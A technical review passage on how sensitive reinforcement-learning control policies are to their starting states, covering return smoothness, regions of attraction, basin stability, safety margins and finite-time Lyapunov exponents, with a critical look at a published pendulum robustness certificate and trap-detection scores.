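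The return is smooth only if the reward and the discount factor happen to match. If the reward is W(x) − γW(bx) for some smooth periodic function W, the second term cancels the first term of the next step's discounted reward, and the return is W(x). For any given reward that isn't constant, this happens for only finitely many discount factors. *Dimensions of surface repellers and attractors of non-linear planar IFSs* (2026) extends the result to rewards with only a limited degree of smoothness. Similarly, the logistic map's return with reward x has no derivative at any starting state once γ is at least ½, the value at which −ln γ equals the map's Lyapunov exponent, ln 2. In these simple systems, a chaotic closed loop almost always has a rough return. The proofs don't carry over to a walking robot, whose dynamics stretch some directions and shrink others, both unevenly, but it would be surprising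 if its return were usually smooth.

Pfrommer and colleagues ask whether V stays continuous under every reward in a family that distinguishes any two states, such as rewards that each equal one component of the state. If the reward may also change from step to step, gaps can no longer go undetected because their effects on the return happen to cancel. On a bounded state space, V is then Hölder with exponent α under all these rewards, along with a matching condition on changed actions, only if gaps grow no faster than γ^(−t/α). This is the same relation between growth, discount and α as before, but it now holds in both directions. A policy whose return is steady under its own reward may therefore have a very unsteady return under another, which matters if the policy will be judged by something other than its training reward.

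The assumptions also exclude some common tasks. The dynamics, policy and reward must all be Lipschitz, which rules out dynamics with hard foot contacts and rewards with a one-off bonus for reaching a goal. The gap between trajectories must also stay within Kδe^(λt) at every step, and measuring λ gives no value for K. Harder and Peitz avoid K by using the largest growth in any single step, but this is pessimistic. The logistic map stretches gaps by a factor of up to 4 in one step but only 2 on average, so their guaranteed exponent is half what the average growth would give.

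Finite episodes are different again. If the dynamics are differentiable and the episode ends after a fixed number of steps, the return is a finite sum of smooth functions of the start, and so is smooth itself. Rudd-Jones and colleagues bound its slope, for an episode of T steps, by

K_R · ((γK_f)^T − 1) / (γK_f − 1)

where K_R is the steepness of the reward and K_f is the most that one step of the closed loop can stretch a gap. With γ = 0.99, K_f = 1.175 and T = 1,000, the bound is more than 10⁶⁶ times K_R. Nobody could distinguish such a curve from a fractal by plotting it. Young and Pugeault call the return surface of their policies fractal, but they score the policies on total reward over 1,000 steps, for which "extremely steep" is the safer description.

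### Reward exponents and a sweep of starts

Young and Pugeault treated the sequence of rewards from a trained policy as a one-dimensional trajectory and estimated its exponent. On the point-mass and cart-pole tasks, the exponent was negative for all three algorithms, including Dreamer V3, whose state trajectories separate on those tasks. It was positive on the three walker tasks and the cheetah task.

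The reward exponent is less well founded than the state exponent. Many different states earn the same reward, so the current reward doesn't determine the next one, and the rewards don't form a dynamical system of their own. The reward exponent is better read as the average rate at which small gaps in reward grow or close. Read this way, it is useful for distinguishing the cart-pole, where divergence hardly affects the score, from the walker, where divergence does affect it.

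Young and Pugeault then took a SAC policy for the walking task and displaced its starting state by varying amounts in one fixed direction. The total reward oscillated rapidly as the displacement changed, and some displacements caused heavy losses even though the policy did well on average. Because the return may drop at one displacement and recover at a slightly larger one, testing a policy only at the largest expected displacement does not show that it is safe at smaller ones. The sweep covered one policy and one direction, so it shows that bad starts lie among good ones but not how common they are.

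### Random actions and noisy states

Randomness can make the expected return smooth even when every individual run remains sensitive to its starting state. Harder and Peitz add a little Gaussian noise to the state before each step and prove that, for a bounded and differentiable reward, the expected return is then differentiable with respect to the starting state. Because of the noise, two close starts lead to nearly the same mixture of outcomes. Their formula can also be used to bound the slope. With a single state component, rewards between −1 and 1, γ = 0.99 and noise of standard deviation 0.01, displacing the start by 10⁻⁴ changes the expected return by at most about 0.8, apart from any change in the first reward, and halving the noise doubles this limit. For comparison, the return can range from −100 to 100.

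Policies that sample their actions also add noise. Wang, Herbert and Gao (2024) show in *Mollification Effects of Policy Gradient Methods* that a Gaussian policy averages the return over nearby actions, which smooths it as heat flow smooths a temperature profile. The policy's variance corresponds to the time over which heat flows, so more variance means more smoothing. Their result concerns actions and policy parameters, but it carries over to the starting state when the action noise affects every part of the next state, as in the running example. On a legged robot, noise in the motor torques disturbs the joint velocities first and the positions only later, so smoothing in some directions would take several steps.

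Too little or too much noise can make training fail. Wang and colleagues trained the hopper to stand with four noise levels. Standard deviations of 0.05 and 0.5 worked, but 0.005 left the training objective too rough and 5 smoothed out the solution. Training did worse on a simulated two-propeller drone, which balances only if both propellers push equally. The best policy is therefore a narrow spike in the objective, and training that began at that policy lost it after one round of updates. Noise also smooths only the return of the noisy policy. A policy trained with random actions but deployed with its mean action has the deterministic return, which may be rough. After successful training, however, the hopper's deterministic return was smooth around the final parameters, although it had been fractal around the initial ones.

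Rudd-Jones and colleagues consider the whole distribution of returns from a starting state. They compare two distributions by the *1-Wasserstein distance*, the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one into the other. Suppose that, for a fixed action, displacing the state by one unit moves the distribution of the next state by at most K_P. Under their theorem, if γK_P is below 1, the return distribution moves by at most K_R/(1 − γK_P) per unit of displacement, however long the episode. The bound on the return of a single trajectory, by contrast, grows without limit as the episode lengthens whenever γK_f is above 1. Their proof compares the two next states as though the policy chose the same action in both, so the constant should include a further term for how quickly the policy's choices vary with the state.

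The advantage disappears if the system is deterministic and fully observed. Each start then has one return, the distance between two distributions is the difference between two numbers, and K_P equals K_f. Rudd-Jones and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that noise and partial observation make K_P much smaller in most practical problems. This seems too optimistic, because the Wasserstein distance between two distributions is never smaller than the difference between their means. In the running example's plant, s′ = 2s + u, adding noise to the next state leaves the means twice as far apart as the states were, so K_P is still at least 2. With γ = 0.99, the theorem requires K_P below about 1.01, which excludes any plant that is noticeably unstable under a fixed action.

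The condition also fails at the boundary between two attractors, as they acknowledge. If one attractor yields a return of +100 and the other −100, a start where both outcomes are equally likely has an expected return of 0, which no run earns. The return distribution at least shows both outcomes.

Where the theorem does hold, the expected return is also Lipschitz, so the claimed benefit is for training. The experiments compared QRDQN, which learns the distribution of returns, with DQN, which learns only the mean, on two chaotic maps and two simulated fluid flows. On the logistic map, both methods learned similar average returns, but QRDQN's training error varied more smoothly from state to state. QRDQN performed better than DQN in the flows, where chaos persists, but gained little on the maps, where a good policy removes the chaos. PPO, which samples its actions randomly, learned in about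 a fifth of the time either method took.

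## The set of starts that succeed and the distance to its edge

A return can take any value, but success and failure divide the starting states into two sets with an edge between them.

### Converging and staying safe

Detailleur, Wahby and colleagues (2025), in *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification*, give the standard definition for a closed loop with a neural-network policy. The *region of attraction* of the goal is the set of starting states from which the state converges to the goal. They also require the goal to be stable. For any distance ε, there must be a distance δ such that every run starting within δ of the goal stays within ε of it forever. This excludes goals that nearby runs reach only after moving far away. If the region is the whole state space, the goal is *globally* asymptotically stable. In the running example, the goal is only *locally* asymptotically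 stable, because the region is −1 < s < 1.

Serry, Fitzsimmons and Liu (2026) prove in *Safe and Robust Domains of Attraction for Discrete-Time Systems* that the set of successful starts is open if the dynamics are continuous and nearby starts converge to the goal fast enough. This means every successful start has a small ball of other successful starts around it, so its distance to the edge is positive, though it may be tiny. Hard foot contacts make the dynamics discontinuous, so the proof doesn't cover them.

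Unlike convergence, safety depends on every state in a run, not just the one where it ends. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) starts from a *failure set*, the states that a system must never enter. A state outside this set can still be unsafe, for example when a drone is flying towards an obstacle too fast to avoid it. A policy's *safe set* contains the starts from which that policy keeps the system out of the failure set. *Safe Score Matching* (Li, Kim and Herbert, 2026) calls this the policy's feasible region, and distinguishes it from the set of starts that at least one policy could keep safe.

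That distinction matters for whether more training could move the edge. Between −1 and 1, the policy in the running example never uses an action larger than 1. If the actuator can't deliver more than 1, no policy can recover a start beyond 1, because even the largest action moves the state from 1.01 to 1.02. If the actuator can deliver 2, a better policy could recover any start below 2.

Neither the region of attraction nor the safe set contains the other. Suppose an obstacle occupies the states from 0.6 to 0.7 in the running example. The run from 0.9 converges to the goal but passes through 0.677 at step 2, so 0.9 is in the region of attraction but not in the safe set. The run from 1.2 never meets the obstacle but grows without limit, so 1.2 is only in the safe set. A start at 0.99 also counts as safe, because its run jumps over the obstacle from 0.742 to 0.576 in one step. A physical object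 making that move would probably hit the obstacle, and Hsu and colleagues caution that discrete-time models need a separate check between steps.

Many tasks require both properties, so Serry and colleagues study the starts from which every run converges and stays within the allowed states under any disturbances within a stated bound. Adding the obstacle to the running example breaks this set into pieces, even without disturbances. The set includes 0.85 and 0.92 but not 0.8 or 0.9. A start at 0.85 is 0.15 from the edge of the region of attraction but only about 0.02 from the nearest start that hits the obstacle.

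### Margin, worst margin and coverage

The *starting-state margin* of a start s₀, for a chosen set R of successful starts, is

m(s₀) = inf { ‖d‖ : s₀ + d is not in R }

The margin m(s₀) is the size of the smallest perturbation d that leads to failure. For the region of attraction in the running example, m(s₀) = 1 − |s₀|, so a start at 0.9 has a margin of 0.1.

Complex-systems researchers already had several names for this distance, which they usually measure from the attractor. *Stability threshold approach for complex dynamical systems* (Klinshov, Nekorkin and Kurths, 2015) calls it the *stability threshold* and compares it to the highest bullet energy that a bulletproof vest is guaranteed to withstand. In fluid dynamics, *An optimisation approach for analysing nonlinear stability with transition to turbulence* (2014) uses the term *minimal seed* for the smallest disturbance that takes the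 system out of the region of attraction. *Computing Resilience Measures in Dynamical Systems* (Morr, Kuehn and Datseris, 2025) uses *minimal critical shock* and counts only disturbances that a stated distribution could produce. In the running example, all three would be 1, the margin of a start at the goal.

A single figure for a policy has to combine many starts. The *worst margin* is the smallest margin among the intended starts, and it is zero if any of them fails. *Coverage* is the share of starts, under a stated distribution, from which the policy succeeds. The following values are for the running example, with starts drawn uniformly from several ranges.

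| Intended starts | Coverage | Worst margin |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 to 0.5 | 100% | 0.5 |
| −0.9 to 0.9 | 100% | 0.1 |
| −0.99 to 0.99 | 100% | 0.01 |
| −1.2 to 1.2 | 83% | 0 |
| −2 to 2 | 50% | 0 |

Coverage stops being informative once every intended start succeeds, and the worst margin stops being informative once one of them fails.

Coverage is close to *basin stability*, which Menck, Heitzig and colleagues (2013) introduced in *How basin stability complements the linear-stability paradigm*. A basin is another name for a region of attraction. Writing B for the basin and Q for a chosen box of starting states, they measure

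S = Vol(B ∩ Q) / Vol(Q)

S is estimated by drawing T starts at random from Q, running the system from each, and dividing the number that converge by T. The standard error is √(S(1 − S)/T), which stays below 0.023 for 500 runs regardless of the number of state components. The result depends on Q, however. In the table, coverage for the same policy falls from 83 to 50 percent when the range widens.

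Menck and colleagues wanted a measure to detect changes that a local growth rate misses. In their simple model of the Amazon, forest cover recovers from small losses but collapses below a critical level. As the climate dries, this critical level rises towards the forested state. The recovery rate near that state stays constant, so it does not show that smaller and smaller losses would destroy the forest. The Lyapunov exponent of the running example has the same limitation.

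Runs that start near the edge also take longer to classify. Morr and colleagues note that convergence time often grows without limit as the start approaches the edge. In the running example, the state takes 10 steps to come within 0.01 of the goal when it starts at 0.9, and 13 when it starts at 0.99. Each further tenfold reduction in the starting distance from 1 adds about three steps. Any test of fixed length will therefore leave a thin layer of starts near the edge undecided or misjudged.

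### The reachability margin

In control theory, "safety margin" can also refer to distances measured along the whole run. (Gain and delay margins are different again, since they concern errors inside the feedback loop.) Hsu and colleagues use a *margin function* g(s), typically the distance from s to the failure set, with a negative sign inside that set. For a fixed policy with no disturbances, the safety value of a start is

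V(s₀) = min over all t of g(sₜ)

V measures how close the run ever comes to failure, and the start is safe if V is not negative. Li and colleagues define the same quantity with the opposite sign. Hsu and colleagues' own version assumes the best possible control against the worst possible disturbance, so it describes what could be achieved rather than what a particular trained policy does.

Suppose that the running example fails when |s| reaches 1.5. A run from 0.9 only moves inward, so it is closest to failure at the start, and V = 0.6. Its starting-state margin is only 0.1, because every start beyond 1 eventually passes 1.5. A run from s = 1 stays there forever, which gives V = 0.5, but any outward perturbation leads to failure. A reachability margin of 0.5 is useful if the failure boundary might be up to 0.5 closer than expected, but it doesn't mean that the start can safely move by 0.5.

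### Metres, radians and the choice of norm

Imagine a pole balanced on a cart, with x for the cart's position in metres and θ for the pole's tilt in radians. Suppose that the policy fails from any start where 2x + 5θ is at least 1. Either a shift of 0.5 metres or a tilt of 0.2 radians (about 11.5 degrees) is then enough to reach the edge from x = 0, θ = 0. The margin of that start depends on how we combine the two numbers:

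| Unit of tilt | Square root of summed squares | Larger of the two | Sum of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radians | 0.186 | 0.143 | 0.200 |
| Degrees | 0.500 | 0.479 | 0.500 |

The unit of angle also changes which perturbation counts as the smallest that causes failure. Under the Euclidean norm, the smallest is a shift of 0.07 metres combined with a tilt of 9.9 degrees if angles are measured in radians, but a shift of 0.5 metres with almost no tilt if they are measured in degrees. An engineer looking for the policy's weak point would therefore look in a different place depending on the unit, although the policy and its failures are the same.

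Morr and colleagues suggest a weighted norm for states that mix different kinds of quantity and a periodic one for angles, so that 359 degrees and 1 degree are 2 degrees apart. One sensible weighting divides each component by the size of the disturbance expected in it. If the cart is typically off by 0.1 metres and the pole by 0.05 radians, the margin is about 3.1 typical disturbances in either unit. Coverage avoids the problem, because converting the starts to other units doesn't change which ones succeed, but it requires a distribution of starts, which may be just as hard to justify.

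### Why coverage can hide a nearby failure

In high dimensions, a start can have almost no margin even when coverage is nearly perfect. Suppose the intended starts fill an 18-dimensional box, with one dimension for each state component of the simulated walker, and the policy fails only when all 18 components are above their midpoints. The failing starts then fill a block half as wide as the box in every dimension. This block takes up 1/2¹⁸ of the volume, about four parts in a million, so coverage is 99.9996 percent. But one corner of the block is at the centre of the box, so a start there has zero margin.

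Klinshov and colleagues derive a general rule for random pushes of a fixed size q from an attractor with N state components. If q is slightly larger than the stability threshold σ, the pushes that fail form a small cap on a sphere. The width of the cap grows like √(q − σ) and its area like the width to the power N − 1, so

1 − S ∝ (q − σ)^((N−1)/2)

With 18 components and pushes one percent above the threshold, the fraction of pushes that cause failure is on the order of 10⁻¹⁷. Even much larger pushes can miss the weak direction. If the edge is flat and the pushes are twice as large as the distance to it, they cross it in 33 percent of directions in two dimensions and 25 percent in three. The share falls to about 1.5 percent in 18 dimensions and about five in a hundred million in 100 dimensions.

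Klinshov and colleagues therefore search for the edge directly. Their method moves outward from the attractor until it leaves the region, locates the crossing point, and then moves along the edge towards the attractor until it can get no closer. The method needs a smooth edge. It can also stop at a point that is only locally closest, so they repeat it from several places. The distance to any failing start found this way is an upper limit on the margin, but there may be a closer failing start.

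The two measures can differ on which pushes are most dangerous. For a pendulum under a constant driving force, Klinshov and colleagues found that the nearest edge lies on the side of negative pushes once the force exceeds about 0.15. Yet negative pushes were safer than positive ones by basin stability at every force they tried. The basin-stability ranking is more useful to designers who expect random disturbances, and the threshold to those worried about the worst case.

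The distance to the edge can also be a poor guide to how much of the state space a region of attraction covers. In *Basins with Tentacles*, Zhang and Strogatz (2021) simulated a ring of 83 oscillators, each of which adjusts its timing to its two neighbours. The ring can settle into many patterns. For each pattern, they pushed the ring in 1,000 random directions and recorded how far it could go before first leaving that pattern's region of attraction. Boxes of that size around all the patterns would cover no more than 10⁻³⁴ of the state space, yet random starts almost always led to one of the patterns. Nearly all of each region's volume lies in long, thin "tentacles" far from the pattern itself.

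*The tentacles landscape* (Groisman, 2026) proves a version of this for a closely related ring of n oscillators. The nearest edge of the fully synchronised state's region is π/√2 (about 2.2) from that state, however large n is. In a typical direction, the edge is about (π/2)√(n/ln n) away, or roughly 19 for a thousand oscillators. The worst direction pushes two neighbouring oscillators apart and leaves the rest alone, which random pushes almost never do.

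*Rare but stable* (2026) found no tentacles in a high-dimensional model of "swarmalators", oscillators that also move around. The regions it studied end at a compact core. Whether the regions of trained policies have tentacles seems to be an open question, but a counting argument by Zhang and Strogatz suggests that these regions are unlikely to all fit in small boxes. If every region fitted in a box half as wide as the state space in every dimension, filling an 18-dimensional space would take at least 262,144 regions. A robot with only a few possible outcomes, such as standing or lying on the floor, must therefore have some regions that extend further, though these could be broad rather than thin.

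The mismatch between coverage and margin is most extreme in a *riddled* basin, where failing starts lie arbitrarily close to every successful one. Coverage can then be high while every margin is zero. *Potentials and Limits to Basin Stability Estimation* (2016) tests the sampling method on systems with such basins. These systems don't contradict Serry and colleagues' proof, because their attractors don't meet its stability condition.

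### Policies that settle near the goal

Trained networks rarely output exactly the right action at the goal. Suppose that the policy in the running example always pushes 0.05 too far in the positive direction, which makes the closed loop

f(s) = 0.5s + 0.5s³ + 0.05

The state now settles at about 0.101 instead of 0. Under the strict definition, the goal's region of attraction is empty and coverage is zero, which is misleading because the policy still brings the state close to the goal.

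*Practical stability* requires only that the state converge to a neighbourhood of the goal and stay there. With a tolerance of 0.15 around the goal, every start between about −1.047 and 0.946 succeeds. The small error in the action also cuts the margin of a start at 0.9 from 0.1 to 0.046. If the tolerance were 0.1, every start would fail, so a margin or coverage figure of this kind is of little use unless the tolerance is reported with it.

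de Priester and Sanfelice (2026), in *Intrinsic Closed-Loop Practical Asymptotic Stability in Discrete-Time Reinforcement Learning*, prove that ordinary training for discounted return can be enough to provide this property. Their result covers deterministic continuous control tasks where the aim is to bring the state to a target set. They treat the network's approximation error and the effect of discounting as bounded disturbances, and show that a near-optimal policy brings the state into a bounded neighbourhood of the target. The neighbourhood shrinks to nothing as the approximation error goes to zero and then γ goes to 1. *Stochastic Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees for Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems* (2024) likewise concludes that reinforcement learning in practice manages to learn only a practically stabilising policy, and adds a locally stabilising controller to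 obtain exact convergence.

The running example shows why γ matters. Let the cost at each step be s² + u². With γ = 0.99, the optimal policy multiplies the state by about 0.39 per step. With γ = 0.2, it multiplies the state by about 1.38, so the state grows. For any γ below 1/3, the later costs of a growing state are discounted so heavily that stopping the growth isn't worth the control effort. Typical discount factors are far above 1/3, but the limit differs from task to task. The theorem is reassuring about the usual training objective, but a user still has to find out how close to optimal a particular network is, and from which starts.

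### Walking without a resting point

A walking robot's policy has to converge to a gait instead of a resting state. The usual way to test this is to record the state once per stride, for example whenever a chosen foot hits the ground. The *Poincaré return map* P maps each recorded state to the next. A perfectly regular gait is a fixed point of this map, x* = P(x*). The gait is stable if small deviations from it die out over successive strides. According to *Learning Quadruped Walking from Seconds of Demonstration* (2026), this happens exactly when all the eigenvalues of the linearised map at x* are smaller than 1 in magnitude.

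The region of attraction becomes the set of footfall states from which later footfalls converge to x*. Because P leaves out the time between footfalls, a walker that resumes its gait late counts as fully recovered. Forward position must also be left out of the state, because differences in it can persist. *HALO* (2026), which learns simplified models of legged robots, treats P as a partial function, with no value at some states. For example, P would have no value at a state from which the robot falls before its next footfall.

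*Finite-Step Invariant Sets for Hybrid Systems with Probabilistic Guarantees* (2026) studies the compass-gait walker, a simple two-legged model that can walk downhill without motors. The slope supplies exactly the energy that the walker loses at each step, and the resulting gait is stable. Even for this simple model, P has no closed formula, so the set of states from which walking continues is difficult to find.

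A policy with a positive Lyapunov exponent, such as those Young and Pugeault measured on the walker, may never settle into a repeating gait. One can then ask whether the state converges to a bounded set of upright motions, and Serry and colleagues' definitions allow a set in place of a point. It is simpler to record how long the robot stays upright. *Survivability of Deterministic Dynamical Systems* (2015) measures the share of starts from which a system stays in a desirable region up to time t, the counterpart of basin stability for a safe set.

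In the running example, with |s| < 1.5 as the desirable region and starts drawn uniformly from −1.2 to 1.2, all starts survive the first step, 92 percent survive two, 84 percent survive five, and the share then levels off at 83 percent. On a robot, a curve that levels off suggests that the remaining starts may be safe indefinitely. Under continual random pushes, the curve may keep falling towards zero. No start is then safe forever, and the time to a fall is more useful than the share that survives.

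## Growth over a fixed horizon and the safety scores built on it

An episode lasts a limited number of steps, so a user may care more about how much a perturbation grows over those steps than about its average growth over an infinite run. The *finite-time Lyapunov exponent* measures this growth separately for each starting state. Nasir and Zenati use it to bound how far apart two nearby runs can end up and to construct a score that they present as a measure of a policy's safety margin.

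### The exponent and its horizon

Write Φ(s₀) for the state T steps after a start at s₀, so that Φ is the closed loop f applied T times. Let J be the Jacobian of Φ at s₀. Multiplying a tiny perturbation of the start by J gives the gap at step T. The *largest singular value* of J, written ‖J‖, is the greatest factor by which J stretches a perturbation in any direction. The finite-time exponent is

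σ(s₀, T) = (1/T) · ln ‖J‖

With one state component, ‖J‖ is the product of the slopes along the run. In the running example, starting from 0.9 gives slopes of 1.715, 1.495 and 1.188 in the first three steps. Their product is 3.05, which gives an exponent of ln(3.05)/3, or about +0.37. The later slopes are all below 1, so they gradually undo this growth.

| Horizon T | Total stretch from 0.9 | Finite-time exponent |
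|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.715 | +0.54 |
| 3 | 3.05 | +0.37 |
| 5 | 1.69 | +0.11 |
| 6 | 0.92 | −0.01 |
| 10 | 0.059 | −0.28 |

These values are exact when read as finite-time exponents rather than as estimates of the long-run exponent, and their sign changes between five steps and six. Anyone who reports a finite-time exponent therefore has to report its horizon too.

The units of the state also affect the exponent over a fixed horizon, but not the long-run exponent. Switching angles from radians to degrees can change ‖J‖ by a factor of up to 57.3, which changes the exponent at T = 20 by up to 0.2.

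There is usually no formula for Φ for a trained policy, so researchers approximate its Jacobian with a *finite difference*. They simulate runs from a grid of starting states, subtract the end states of neighbouring runs, and divide by the spacing h between their starts.

### Ridges between outcomes

A map of σ over the starting states often shows *ridges*, narrow lines of high growth. Two states that start close together on opposite sides of a ridge can end up far apart. In fluid dynamics, ridges help locate *Lagrangian coherent structures*, the moving lines and surfaces that organise how a flow carries material. *Separatrices and basins of stability from time series data* (2007) applied the idea to simulated human balance, which depends on feedback from the senses to the muscles. A ridge separated the states in which the body sways around upright from those in which it falls, so it marked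 the edge of a region of attraction.

*Finite Time Lyapunov Exponent Analysis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (Krishna, Brunton and Song, 2023) used ridges to analyse learned control. The study simulated vehicles heading for a fixed goal through a current with two gyres. The current's speed reached 0.314, while a vehicle's own propulsion could add at most 0.1 along each axis, so vehicles often had to use the current to make progress. Most of the experiments used model predictive control, which replans over a short horizon at every step. Two patches of vehicles that started close together on opposite sides of a ridge took different routes and had very different costs. Two other patches started far apart but inside the same ridge-bounded area, and they met on the way. With a policy trained by the reinforcement learning algorithm DDPG, a patch that started on a ridge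 spread out widely, while a neighbouring patch stayed together longer.

Krishna and colleagues also explain why ridges tend to coincide with sharp changes in cost. If the cost is the squared distance from the goal at step T, its gradient with respect to the start is

2 · (Φ(s₀) − goal)ᵀ · J

The gradient can be no larger than twice the final distance from the goal times ‖J‖. At a given final distance, a large gradient therefore requires a large ‖J‖. But a large ‖J‖ doesn't guarantee a large gradient, because the gradient is zero when the vehicle ends exactly at the goal.

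A ridge can also have causes other than a split between outcomes. Krishna and colleagues find ridges where the control law changes abruptly. Such changes are likely to be common in policies that choose among a few discrete actions. *A Critical Comparison of Lagrangian Methods for Coherent Structure Detection* (Hadjighasem, Farazmand and colleagues, 2017) warns that a ridge may only mark high shear, as when two cars in adjacent lanes draw apart because their speeds differ, even though they are heading for the same place. *Attracting Lagrangian Coherent Structures on Riemannian manifolds* (2013) shows that even a line that attracts nearby runs can appear as a ridge, because the runs may separate along the line as they approach it.

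Conversely, an edge may have no ridge. In the running example, σ rises steadily outward from s = 0 and does not peak at the edge, s = 1, because runs beyond the edge separate even faster than runs on it. A ridge appears only if growth falls again on the far side. Walls at 2 and −2 would reduce it there, because neighbouring runs that reach a wall end in the same place. The peak would lie at 1.079 for T = 3 and at 1.0006 for T = 10, moving closer to the edge as the horizon lengthens.

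The same is true of neural-network classifiers if one treats their layers as time steps. *Finite-time Lyapunov exponents of deep neural networks* (2023) found ridges along the boundary between two classes in narrow networks, but the ridges disappeared as the networks became wider. In *Dynamics to decision*, Panahi, Nazerian and Pezeshki (2026) prove that with three or more classes, growth can even be lowest at the boundary. They also compare two training objectives that lead to the same boundary in a simple two-class problem. Growth in the output just before the final conversion to probabilities peaks at the boundary under one objective and is the same everywhere under the other. A map of σ is therefore a good way to find starting states worth testing, but finding out whether a ridge separates success from failure requires running the policy.

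### A bound on separation

Low growth is easier to interpret than high growth. Nasir and Zenati consider a convex region R of starting states, meaning that the straight line between any two starts in R stays inside R. Let σ_max be the highest value of σ(s, T) anywhere in R. Then for any two starts a and b in R,

|Φ(a) − Φ(b)| ≤ e^(σ_max · T) · |a − b|

To prove this, divide the line from a to b into tiny segments. Φ stretches each segment by at most ‖J‖ at that point, and ‖J‖ equals e^(σT) by definition, so it is never more than e^(σ_max · T). Adding up the stretched segments gives the bound. Two runs are therefore sure to be within a tolerance ε of each other at step T if their starts are closer than

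δ = ε · e^(−σ_max · T)

In the running example, with starts from −0.9 to 0.9 and ε = 0.05, the largest stretch for T = 3 is 3.05, so δ is 0.016. For T = 10, the largest stretch is 0.059 and δ is 0.85. The longer horizon gives a much better guarantee here because every run has had time to converge.

The guarantee covers only step T. Before then, two runs can separate and come back together, which matters if there is an obstacle between them, and they can separate again afterwards. If R is the interval from −1.1 to 1.1 and T is 3, the largest stretch is 24.5 and δ is 0.002. The bound then correctly guarantees that runs starting at 0.9995 and 1.0005 are within 0.05 of each other at step 3, although one later converges and the other diverges. Two runs that both fail also satisfy the bound if they are close together at step T.

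σ_max is also hard to find, because it is the maximum over every state in R and a grid gives only the maximum over the points tested. Without a proven limit on J between grid points, δ is an estimate and not a certificate. For example, if we put the walls back at 2 and −2, set T = 10 and place starts 0.1 apart, the largest finite difference is 10, between the starts at 1 and 1.1, and the formula gives δ = 0.005. The starts 1 and 1.004 are less than δ apart, but they end at 1 and 2, a gap twenty times the tolerance of 0.05. The grid misses a narrow range of states just above 1, where the true stretch reaches about 2,700.

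### The pendulum certificate

Nasir and Zenati apply the bound to a SAC policy for the pendulum task in Gymnasium, a widely used library of test environments. The policy has to swing a pendulum upright and keep it there. They choose R as a circle of radius 1.60 around the goal, in a plane whose axes are angle and angular velocity. With T = 20 they report σ_max ≈ 0.7158, so the stretch is

e^(0.7158 × 20) ≈ 1.65 million

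For ε = 0.05, this certifies initial perturbations smaller than 3.0 × 10⁻⁸. According to the task's official documentation, the Farama Foundation's *Pendulum*, the policy receives its observations in single precision. For an angular velocity between 1 and 2, neighbouring single-precision numbers are 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ apart, so the certified limit is a quarter of the smallest change the policy could observe there. Nasir and Zenati describe this limit as small but still a concrete formal guarantee. They also report that all trajectories in the states they analysed converge to the upright position, which suggests that the policy tolerates far larger changes.

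A bound on separation can be this pessimistic even when every run succeeds. The maximum torque in this task, 2, can hold the pendulum still only within about 24 degrees of upright. From rest at 60 degrees, which is inside the circle, the policy has to let the pendulum fall and swing it back up. Somewhere between these angles, two neighbouring starts will lead to different manoeuvres, and their runs may be far apart after 20 steps even if both end upright. A smaller circle that excluded the boundary between the two manoeuvres would probably give a more useful δ.

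The reported σ_max is also questionable because it requires a very small h. A finite difference can't exceed the largest possible distance between two end states divided by h. The documentation limits the angle to between −π and π and the angular velocity to between −8 and 8, so two states are at most 17.2 apart. Combining one difference along each axis can raise the limit on the stretch by a factor of √2, to about 24/h. A stretch of 1.65 million therefore requires an h of at most about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵. Nasir and Zenati don't give h for the pendulum, saying only that it is typically the grid spacing. A grid that fine would need more than 30 billion starts to fill the circle. With an ordinary spacing of 0.01, σ over 20 steps could not exceed 0.39.

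They may have used a separate and much smaller h. Even then the figure would be surprising, because a pendulum falling freely from near upright amplifies a small gap only about a hundredfold in 20 steps. To produce the rest of the growth, the policy would have to change its torque very abruptly between neighbouring states.

A mix-up of time units is another possible explanation. *pendulum_step_numba.py*, a re-implementation of the task, advances the pendulum by 0.05 seconds per step, so 20 steps take one second. If 0.7158 is a growth rate per second, the stretch is e^0.7158, or about 2.05, and δ is 0.024. This δ is roughly 800,000 times the published value and would fit better with the low, flat map of σ that Nasir and Zenati describe for this policy. The paper gives too little detail to decide between these explanations, so anyone who wants to use the certificate should recompute it.

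### Three scores for a policy

To compare policies, Nasir and Zenati propose three single-number scores. *Mean Boundary Repulsion* (MBR) is the average finite-time exponent next to the obstacles. If ∂O is the set of safe grid cells directly beside an unsafe cell, and |∂O| is their number, then

MBR = (1/|∂O|) · Σ σ(s, T), summed over all s in ∂O

They interpret a high MBR as a strong barrier around the obstacles and a wide margin of safety.

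The other two scores measure how strongly runs collect in places other than the goal. To compute them, one starts many runs from random states, stops each after T steps and counts the number n(s) that end in each cell. Let n_goal be the highest count in any goal cell. A cell p outside the goal is a significant peak if its count is a local maximum and is at least a chosen fraction of n_goal. *Aggregated Spurious Attractor Strength* (ASAS) adds up these peaks:

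ASAS = Σ n(p) / n_goal

Some peaks are only places that many runs happen to be passing through at step T. *Temporally-Aware Spurious Attractor Strength* (TASAS) therefore starts new runs from each peak and finds the share E(p) that reach the goal within a set number of steps:

TASAS = Σ n(p) · (1 − E(p)) / n_goal

If every run from a peak reaches the goal, the peak no longer counts. Low values of ASAS and TASAS are good, and Nasir and Zenati treat an ASAS above 1 as a critical lack of robustness.

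They trained a deep Q-network, a standard algorithm for tasks with discrete actions, in three two-dimensional grid worlds. The scores before training and after 1,200 episodes were:

| World | MBR before | MBR after | ASAS before | ASAS after | TASAS before | TASAS after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Wall | 0.0040 | 0.0994 | 21.12 | 0.44 | 21.03 | 0.0544 |
| Scattered Blocks | 0.0845 | 0.0807 | 515.80 | 0.83 | 515.80 | 0.0550 |
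| U-Shape Trap | 0.0101 | 0.0911 | 82.59 | 1.23 | 82.59 | 0.0727 |

They then tested three pre-trained policies on Gymnasium tasks with continuous actions and report only the trap scores for these. ASAS and TASAS were both 0 for the pendulum and for a car that has to build momentum to climb out of a valley. Both were 3.90 for LunarLander, where a spacecraft has to land on a pad.

### High growth beside an obstacle

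MBR assumes that a policy which avoids an obstacle will drive neighbouring runs apart beside it. This can happen when the policy sends some runs around the left side and others around the right. But σ measures only the separation, so it is just as high if one run goes around the obstacle and its neighbour crashes into it, and it is low if the policy steers all nearby runs safely around the same side.

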